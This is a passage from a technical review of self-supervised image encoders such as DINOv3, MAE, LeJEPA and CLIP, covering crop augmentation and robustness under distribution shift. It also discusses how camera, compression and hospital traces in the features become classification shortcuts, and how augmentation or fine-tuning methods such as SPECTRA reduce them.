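Cropping is still an augmentation, and apparently the one DINO needs most. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, trained transformers on ImageNet with DINO's objective alone. Two large crops from different positions gave a linear-probe accuracy of 72.6%, while four differently coloured versions of a single crop gave 38.5%. Someone also has to choose the crop size, and no size was best for every task. With crops of a fixed size, nearest-neighbour classification worked best when each crop covered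 40% of the image, and matching object parts across photographs worked best at 60%.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with the overlap explanation of contrastive learning. When they took the crops from two different images of the same class, accuracy fell to 38.3%, although such pairs should connect the class far better than any colour change could. Wei and colleagues gained a little from same-class pairs, but combined them with ordinary supervised training. The failure may be specific to DINO's objective or to this training setup.

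It is not obvious why colour doesn't become a shortcut when cropping is the only augmentation. In the rendered scenes of von Kügelgen and colleagues, encoders trained with crops alone learned the background colour and little else. Perhaps colour identifies a photograph less well among 142 million than among a few thousand, so the network must learn more. Masking may also help, because the average colour of a crop isn't enough to predict what a hidden patch contains. But masking can't be the main reason, since the Crop setting still reached 82.1% on ImageNet without it. Moutakanni and colleagues say it is unknown why augmentation makes training easier.

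### Why masked prediction needs fewer hand-made views

MAE and I-JEPA use random resized crops but no colour changes or blur. This is partly because of their training losses. A colour histogram can be enough to match two crops, but not to reconstruct missing pixels. A network that encoded only the average colour could fill each gap with a plausible tint, but it would get the edges and textures wrong.

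Masking also varies the input. If an image has 196 patches and the encoder receives 49 of them, there are more than $10^{46}$ ways to choose those 49, so the network practically never sees the same selection of patches from an image twice. This fits an earlier finding, which Moutakanni and colleagues cite, that denoising autoencoders need fewer images than methods that match views.

Predicting hidden features is more likely to fail than predicting pixels, because the targets come from a network that is still learning. When Sunagad and colleagues trained with iBOT alone, without DINO's matching of crops, linear-probe accuracy was 9.4%. I-JEPA avoids this failure with a different design, so the result doesn't rule out feature prediction.

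However, a model that needs fewer augmentations isn't necessarily robust. To reconstruct pixels, MAE has to encode lighting, colour and texture, which often change in a new domain. In experiments by Van Assel and colleagues, its accuracy fell much more than DINO's as corruption increased. *MC-PanDA++* (2026) reports a similar ranking for panoptic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class and separates individual objects. After training only on the source domain, systems built on MAE did consistently worse across four benchmarks than those built on DINOv2, DINOv3 or Franca, a related encoder trained on open datasets. SigLIP 2, trained on images with text, came in between. These encoders differ in training data as well as objective, so the comparison can't show how much of MAE's weakness is due to reconstruction.

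### The largest encoders under distribution shift

DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, about six times as many as DINOv2, and still trains on two large and eight small crops of each image. *DINOv3* reports the following results for linear probes trained on ImageNet and applied unchanged to the other test sets. Web-DINO scales DINOv2's method to 7 billion parameters without selecting the training images. The last three encoders trained on images with text. All figures are accuracies in percent, except in the ImageNet-C column, which gives an error (lower is better).

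| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | 84.8 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 33.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
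| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |

DINOv3 scores within about a point of SigLIP 2 on drawings and everyday objects, and clearly higher on corrupted images. The Perception Encoder is slightly better than DINOv3 on everything except corrupted images. Earlier image-only encoders were well behind SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder on most of these tests.

Little of DINOv3's out-of-distribution gain over DINOv2 comes from its higher ImageNet accuracy, which rose from 87.3% to 88.4%. If out-of-distribution accuracy rose at the same rate on axes stretched near 0% and 100%, roughly as in the plots of Miller and colleagues, ImageNet-R would go from 81.1% to about 82.6%, Sketch from 65.4% to 67.7% and ObjectNet from 66.4% to 68.7%. The actual scores are 8.5, 3.6 and 10.3 points higher than these estimates. The assumed slope is a guess, but no plausible slope would explain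 the gaps on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet.

Two object detectors with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy differed more under distribution shift. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, a detector using a frozen DINOv3 scored 65.6 and one using a fine-tuned Perception Encoder scored 65.3. On COCO-O, which covers the same classes under six kinds of shift, they scored 66.4 and 64.0. Freezing may have contributed to the gap, since fine-tuning can damage features for unfamiliar images.

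Model size alone doesn't explain the differences in the table. EVA-CLIP has 18 billion parameters but scores below DINOv3 on every test. Web-DINO is far larger than DINOv2 but does worse on every test except ObjectNet. The training method can't fully explain the differences either, since Web-DINO and DINOv2 use the same one.

To simplify the method, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) drop the teacher and the stop-gradient in *LeJEPA*. They prevent collapse with a penalty that pushes the features towards an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. They prove that this distribution minimises certain errors of later classifiers when the task isn't known in advance. The encoder still has to match large and small crops of an image. With four views, accuracy on ImageNet was 72.3% when two were large crops but 53.1% when only one was.

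The proof concerns only the shape of the feature cloud. Shuffling the features of different photographs would leave that shape unchanged, but the images would no longer be grouped by class. In practice, ordinary training seems to avoid such shuffled encoders. Across many training runs, the rank correlation between training loss and linear-probe accuracy was about 85%, and nearly 99% after an adjustment for the weight of the penalty.

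LeJEPA's highest reported ImageNet accuracy is 79%, well below DINOv3's, but its model is much smaller and was trained only on ImageNet. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) found that the features don't reach the intended isotropic distribution, because matching views ties the length of a feature vector to its direction. A looser penalty proposed in the paper reached the same ImageNet accuracy in 4.7 times fewer epochs. None of these figures measures accuracy under distribution shift.

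### How much of the robustness is coverage?

DINOv3's training images come mostly from a pool of 17 billion images posted on Instagram. That pool almost certainly contains drawings, paintings and toys, so ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch may not be out of distribution for the encoder.

Research on CLIP suggests that training data matters a great deal for robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) asked why CLIP had much higher effective robustness than earlier networks. They found the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained models on those images, using either the captions or class labels. Both kinds of model followed the same line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, far below the original CLIP, so the captions were not the source of its robustness.

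They also took a SimCLR encoder pretrained without captions on 14.8 million Flickr photographs from the YFCC-15M collection, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted test sets. CLIP, trained on the same collection with full captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, higher than that of models trained on ImageNet. SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV encoders pretrained on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness.

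This is good evidence that the choice of images matters more than captions or a contrastive loss. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because the labelled photographs also came from Flickr, and this more varied labelled set could have produced some of the robustness. The DINOv3 comparison doesn't have this problem, because its classifiers were trained only on ImageNet labels.

Varied training images could help an encoder by teaching it features that work in domains it has never trained on, or simply by including the test domains. An earlier study removed near-duplicates of test images from CLIP's training data, and CLIP still did well, which seemed to favour the first explanation. But Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, about 11 million, were renditions such as sketches, paintings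 and clip art, in the style of the test sets.

They then filtered the training data by style. They used 19,000 hand-sorted images to build classifiers that tell natural photographs from renditions, and extracted 57 million natural photographs from a web collection of 200 million images. They trained CLIP from scratch on these photographs, on mixtures of photographs and renditions, and on a random sample of the same size. They also cleaned the test sets, because several contained images from the wrong domain.

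| 57 million training images | Natural photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Leaving renditions out of the training set cut accuracy on them by more than half, although they make up only about 8% to 14% of the random sample. The ratio stayed much the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not close the gap. The filter was strict, but up to about 2% of the "natural" images may still have been something else, so the 17.8% could be slightly too high.

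It is still far above chance, and training on photographs does help with renditions. Models trained on more natural photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the CLIP model trained only on natural photographs had about the same effective robustness as one trained on the whole mixture. Coverage of drawings therefore can't explain DINOv3's large gain on ObjectNet, though a web collection may cover odd viewpoints and cluttered rooms better than ImageNet does.

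Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only CLIP. They expect their conclusion to hold for other training methods, and the results of Fang and colleagues give some support for this. But removing renditions also removes captions such as "a sketch of a dog", which may matter for CLIP, because it learns to connect images with words, and not for DINOv3. A closer test would be to pretrain one model with DINOv3's method on filtered photographs and another on an unfiltered sample, then compare them. Shen and colleagues did something like this on a small scale when they varied SwAV's pretraining images.

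*DINOv3* also compares training data for an image-only encoder, though to choose images, not to exclude a domain. Each of the shorter training runs used the raw pool, a selection balanced across visual concepts, images retrieved for their similarity to chosen datasets, or the final mixture.

| Training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
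| Balanced selection | 85.4% | 72.3% | 81.3% |
| Retrieved images | 86.7% | 70.7% | 86.0% |
| Final mixture | 87.2% | 72.8% | 87.0% |

Retrieving training images that resemble known datasets raised accuracy by 16 points on iNaturalist but by less than half a point on ObjectNet, where balancing helped more. The choice of training images can therefore change a benchmark score much more than the colour augmentations did in DINOv2. The final mixture also includes ImageNet, and a tenth of the training batches come from it alone.

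If coverage is important, large general encoders should be weakest on images that are rare on the web, and small specialised encoders should be able to compete with them there. In *SEEC* (2026), encoders pretrained on unlabelled close-up photographs of the eye located landmarks in a different eye dataset more accurately than DINOv2 or MAE, although their training set was far smaller than DINOv2's. Balestriero and LeCun found a similar advantage for an encoder pretrained on unlabelled galaxy images, but its margin over a small version of DINOv3 could be narrow. With one labelled example per class, it scored 31.1% against DINOv3's 30.2%.

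Further training on a narrower dataset can also undo some of the benefit of broad coverage. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that CLIP does worse on datasets less like ImageNet after being fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its remedy is to train the encoder to represent the domain explicitly while keeping that information out of the final classifier, which is broadly consistent with the theory of Shen and colleagues.

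## Which traces of cameras, hospitals and backgrounds remain, and can augmentation remove them?

An encoder pretrained on broad data can still record which camera took a photograph or which laboratory stained a slide. Such a trace may be harmless. A linear classifier might recover the camera from the features while an animal classifier doesn't use it. An animal classifier that does use it might stay accurate as long as the same cameras keep photographing the same animals. Accuracy falls only if the classifier uses the trace and the trace then stops matching the label. Few studies test all of these steps.

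### Reading the camera from frozen features

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 frozen encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. Some were trained on ImageNet labels, some without labels (DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo-v3), and some on images with text, like CLIP.

Researchers compressed, sharpened or resized ImageNet photographs and trained a linear classifier to predict the setting used from each encoder's features. The changes were mild. The six JPEG compression settings, for example, combined three fairly high quality levels with two ways of storing colour. With features from image-text encoders, the classifier could predict the compression setting with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about processing.

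Camera traces are harder to test for, because a picture's content can reveal which camera took it. Ramos and colleagues therefore masked the central 95% of each image, leaving too little to recognise the subject, and used different photographers for training and testing. A weak trace of the camera remained. On Flickr photographs from nine manufacturers, every image-text encoder identified the maker more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. No self-supervised encoder exceeded 30%.

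### When a compression setting changes the answer

To test whether the traces affect recognition, Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among the training images. In one arrangement, the test image shared its compression setting with training images of its own class, while all other classes had a different one. In another, it shared its setting with other classes instead. Accuracy differed considerably between the two arrangements for many image-text encoders and some supervised ones, and least for self-supervised encoders.

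When all the training images had one setting and the test image had another, accuracy usually fell only slightly, as expected, since a mismatch with every training image favours no class. A standard robustness test, which alters all the test images in the same way, would therefore miss most of the problem. The two extreme arrangements show how far a trace can mislead a classifier, but they don't measure how often this happens, because each test image needed its own specially built training set.

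In a more natural test, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner among other pictures. All the encoders did worse when the non-matching pictures came from the same type of camera as the query. Some image-text encoders fell from near-perfect accuracy to below 85%. In this task, camera traces clearly interfere with matching by content, though old and new cameras may also differ in ways that people can see.

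### How the traces become shortcuts

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that encoders learn these traces because the traces help predict the label. For example, photographs of football tend to be taken with longer lenses than photographs of plots of land. The link between compression and class in ImageNet is weak, but a controlled experiment shows the effect of a stronger link.

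In one experiment, researchers recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They gave a chosen share of the images their class's setting and the rest a random one, then trained a supervised ResNet-50 on the result. When class and setting were uncorrelated, the setting could be predicted from the model's features at close to chance level. As the correlation grew, the setting became easier to predict and interfered more with recognition. Accuracy rose on test images that kept the same link between class and compression, which shows that the classifier used the trace. At high correlations, accuracy fell on the original test images, which lacked that link.

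The features also contained more information about resizing, camera maker and aperture, although only compression had been deliberately linked to the class. Training seems to have made the network sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general.

A similar experiment with real camera settings used three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images, chosen so that the settings correlated with the caption's topic to different degrees. When the correlation was stronger, the camera type interfered more with retrieval. But the accuracy with which the settings could be predicted from the features did not change consistently, so this accuracy can be a poor guide to how much a trace affects retrieval.

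Even without labels, traces of the camera can help an encoder match two views of a photograph, because both views come from the same camera. The hash pixels of Saunshi and colleagues help in much the same way. If 88 camera models were equally common, about 93 of SimCLR's 8,190 negatives would share the anchor's camera model. An encoder that identified camera models perfectly could then reduce the loss from 9.01 to about 4.5 without using the picture's content. Stojnić and colleagues say view matching is why self-supervised encoders are not fully invariant to cameras, but their controlled experiments cover only training with labels or captions.

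### Removing camera traces

DINOv2's colour augmentations (colour jitter, greyscale and blur) disturb the fine patterns that a camera or compression program leaves, which may explain why self-supervised encoders carry weaker traces. To test this, Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP model with and without these augmentations. The augmentations greatly reduced both the information about processing in the features and its effect on recognition. They reduced information about cameras less, and less consistently. They can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another image-text encoder, doesn't use strong augmentations but still carries less information about compression than some similar encoders.

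Stojnić and colleagues compared the same augmentations with a correction applied after training. The correction keeps the encoder frozen and adds one linear layer to its output. A classifier is trained to predict the compression setting from the corrected features, while the layer is trained to prevent this, to keep the features close to the originals, and to push apart the features of images with the same setting. The table shows the results for a supervised ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. The two "effect" columns give the gap, in percentage points, between the helpful and the misleading arrangement.

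| Treatment | JPEG setting read from features | Camera maker read from features | Effect of JPEG on recognition | Effect of camera type on retrieval | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Augmentations | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Later correction | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

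With both treatments, the features still reveal the compression setting and the camera maker well above the chance levels of 17% and 11%, but compression barely affects recognition. A treatment can therefore make a trace much less harmful without erasing it. *Invisible Shortcuts* says that the treatments do not reduce accuracy. That holds for the large published encoders it corrected, but this ResNet-50 lost 1.7 points with both.

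The augmentations also helped under other distribution shifts, raising the ResNet-50's accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. However, weaker reliance on colour and texture would explain these gains just as well as the removal of camera traces. Colour distortion also helped on sketches in experiments by Hermann and colleagues.

The later correction is a somewhat better test because it does not change the colours of the training images. It often raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, especially for the encoders with the strongest traces. It sometimes lowered accuracy for DINOv2, which had little to correct.

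These findings also bear on whether large encoders can do without colour augmentation. Moutakanni and colleagues removed it from DINOv2 but did not test for camera traces, which could become stronger without noticeably changing ordinary benchmark scores.

### Features that group by hospital

Laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue, and the features of encoders pretrained on tissue images reflect these differences. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten such encoders on 2,000 image patches of five cancer types from five medical centres. Using features from the three encoders with the strongest traces, a linear classifier could identify a patch's medical centre with 98.7% to 99.3% accuracy.

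They also introduced a robustness index. For every patch, it counts how many of the 50 nearest neighbours share its class and how many share its centre:

$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours of the same class}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

The index was 0.74 for Phikon-v2 and 1.2 for Virchow2, the only encoder above 1. The others were therefore organised more by hospital than by cancer type.

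PathoROB, a larger benchmark published in June 2026, uses a different formula with the same name:

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

$SO$ counts neighbours of the same class from another centre, and $OS$ counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. Suppose that 30 of a patch's neighbours share both its class and centre, 5 share only the class and 15 share only the centre. The older index is 35/45, or 0.78, and the newer one is 5/20, or 0.25, so values from the two formulas are not comparable. The newer index ignores neighbours that share both class and centre, because either could have brought them close.

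BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped develop PathoROB, reports that the benchmark covers 20 encoders and 34 medical centres, and that classifiers could identify the centre from the encoders' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the newer index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 across the 20 encoders, and that encoders trained on more data tended to score higher.

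Classifiers use these traces. De Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier on breast and colon tissue, with samples of both from all five centres. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of the neighbours that caused a mistake would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did. BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

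The drop in accuracy at a new hospital depends on the encoder, the task and the labelled data. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study of soft tissue tumours, tested seven models under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several, including Virchow, were fairly robust, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. Yet Virchow scored 0.93 on the older robustness index, which means its features group slightly more by hospital than by cancer type. Such features can therefore still support a fairly robust classifier.

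Scanner differences can cause harm besides lower accuracy. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study that scanned the same slides on different devices. The classifiers' ability to rank cases stayed largely stable, but the probabilities they gave shifted with the scanner. If a hospital orders a further test whenever the probability exceeds a fixed threshold, a new scanner could change which patients receive it.

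### Changing the stain, or changing the features

Most recent pathology encoders are trained with DINOv2 or its successor, and the usual augmentations evidently have not removed traces of the hospital. Stain augmentation imitates the variation between laboratories more closely, and it worked well when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on Camelyon17. But changing colours doesn't reproduce differences between scanners in optics, resolution, compression or image processing.

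Stain normalisation gives all slides a standard appearance, rather than varying their appearance as augmentation does. *SemaNorm* (2026) found that conventional normalisation shifted the features of even stain-robust encoders, and suggests that it may alter the tissue's apparent content. PANDA-PLUS-Bench reports that performance still dropped between centres when normalisation was combined with a statistical correction of the features.

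Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, offer a possible reason why correcting the features falls short. A correction applied only to the output can't change how the earlier blocks process the image. When they fine-tuned an encoder to ignore acquisition differences, its ability to match the same tissue across scanners improved throughout the network, reaching a given level about eight blocks earlier than before fine-tuning. The scanner's effect had looked easy to undo in a two-dimensional plot, where changing the scanner seemed to move all the features in one direction.

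SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, replaces simulated changes with real ones. It uses a public dataset in which researchers prepared closely matched tissue sections with 13 staining protocols and scanned them on seven scanners. This gives 91 images of each of 16,278 locations. Training then works as follows:

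1. Pick two combinations of scanner and stain, and 900 locations.
2. Take one location under the first combination as the anchor.
3. Use the same location under the second combination as its positive partner.
4. Use the other 899 locations under the second combination as negatives.
5. Repeat for all locations, in both directions, and update a small set of added weights with a weighted form of InfoNCE.

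All the candidates share the same scanner and stain, so recognising either doesn't help to find the partner. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' terms, the positive pairs make scanner and stain part of the style. Lewis and colleagues also drew negatives from a single domain in one comparison, and accuracy on the unseen colour fell, but their positive pairs did not connect different domains.

The next table gives PathoROB's index for the five encoders that both groups fine-tuned.

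| Encoder | Before | After fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Fine-tuning brings encoders with very different starting points close to 0.9. The SPECTRA figures are somewhat inflated because its developers used the same index to decide when to stop training. Filiot and colleagues' method is hard to assess because their paper does not describe the training objective or data.

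SPECTRA also improved matching for scanners and stains left out of training. With 256 candidates, the seven encoders found the right location on another scanner 75–98% of the time before fine-tuning and over 99% afterwards. Across stains, the rate rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The tissue locations were the same as in training, so these results don't show whether the improvement extends to new tissue.

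Both papers acknowledge that the index doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy at a new hospital. Filiot and colleagues come closest to showing why the index should matter for that accuracy, using slides from five centres that their fine-tuning had not used. Before fine-tuning, automatic clustering of Phikon-v2's features produced groups that partly matched the hospitals and had no relation to whether the tissue contained a tumour. Afterwards, the groups largely matched tumour and normal tissue and had almost no relation to the hospital.

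### Why crops leave the background in place

If a bird stands in front of a lake, two crops of the photograph usually both show water. Colour jitter may turn the water green but doesn't remove it. The standard augmentations therefore don't train an encoder to ignore the background, which can help it match the views. This may be why SimCLR did so badly on the worst group in Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the kind of bird.

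Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, argue that common augmentations can also create unwanted invariances, which make the encoder more dependent on a spurious feature. To counter this, they prune weights in the encoder's later layers during pretraining, which alters the features instead of the image. The method needs no class or group labels, so it can help when nobody knows what the shortcut is. For the same reason, it can't guarantee that the information it removes is spurious.

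A user who knows that the background is the shortcut can replace it. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, use one program to find the object named by the label and another to trace its outline. An image generator then paints a new background from a prompt such as "lake" or "forest" and leaves the object unchanged. They make four versions of each training image, and any two form a positive pair. Because the backgrounds in a pair differ, an encoder can't use them to match the views.

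They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it contrastively on these pairs for ten epochs, and then fine-tuned it on labels with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. MetaShift and NICO++ are other benchmarks in which the context changes. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Training | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
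| Ordinary supervised training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| GroupDRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Best other method in the comparison | 92.4% | 78.3% | 87.3% |
| New backgrounds, contrastive training and GroupDRO | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

On Waterbirds, GroupDRO accounts for nearly all of the improvement over ordinary training. The new method's lead over the best alternative is well within the variation between runs on Waterbirds and NICO++, and is sizeable only on MetaShift.

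An ablation by Yadav and colleagues better isolates the effect of the contrastive step. When they used the new images for supervised training without this step, accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 89.6%. So pairing images with different backgrounds adds about 3 points over using the same images only as extra training data. They did not test whether the background can still be predicted from the features, so the gain could come from features that retain less information about the background or from a classifier that relies on that information less.

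This method also needs far more supervision than SimCLR. It uses class labels to find the objects and group labels during fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that label-free pretraining can remove background shortcuts. Generated images may also introduce traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on identically compressed images from Stable Diffusion, and these networks were still about as sensitive to compression and resizing as those trained on real photographs. The generator may have copied traces from its training data.

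### When the trace is also useful information

Whether a trace is a nuisance depends on the task. Compression can cause errors in a network that relies on fine pixel patterns, but those patterns also help to distinguish real photographs from generated ones. In experiments by Stojnić and colleagues, networks trained on images whose compression was strongly linked to their class detected generated images better than the network trained on ordinary ImageNet.

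In pathology, Filiot and colleagues argue that stain and scanner mostly add noise, so removing their traces should lose no useful information and may make the biology easier to detect. Most of their results support this. All ten encoders improved on average across 63 whole-slide tasks, and nine predicted gene expression better.

SPECTRA's results are more mixed. Its seven encoders also improved on average at predicting gene expression and at classifying whole slides. But on a classification task built from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. In this archive, each source hospital code is used for only one cancer type, so an encoder that recognises the source can guess the cancer. The paper leaves open whether accuracy fell because fine-tuning removed this shortcut or because it removed useful biological information.

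One PathoROB test uses balanced numbers of TCGA images, with each pair of cancer types coming from the same two hospitals, so the hospital does not predict the class. After SPECTRA, balanced accuracy on this test changed by between −1.5 and +0.9 points, much less than the average 5-point drop on the other task. This suggests that much of that drop came from losing the hospital shortcut, although the two tasks cover different classes.

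SPECTRA's encoder is still likely, in principle, to lose some biological information. The differently stained slides in its training data come from neighbouring slices of tissue, which do not contain exactly the same cells. Treating these slides as a positive pair teaches the encoder to ignore small differences that may be real.

Backgrounds pose the same problem. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on camera-trap photographs, they changed the backgrounds but preserved each animal's habitat, which requires species labels. Replacing every background at random needs no labels, but it can remove habitat from the features, and a later classifier can't recover it. If the features keep the habitat, the classifier can still learn not to depend on it, provided that its labelled images show the same animals in enough different places.
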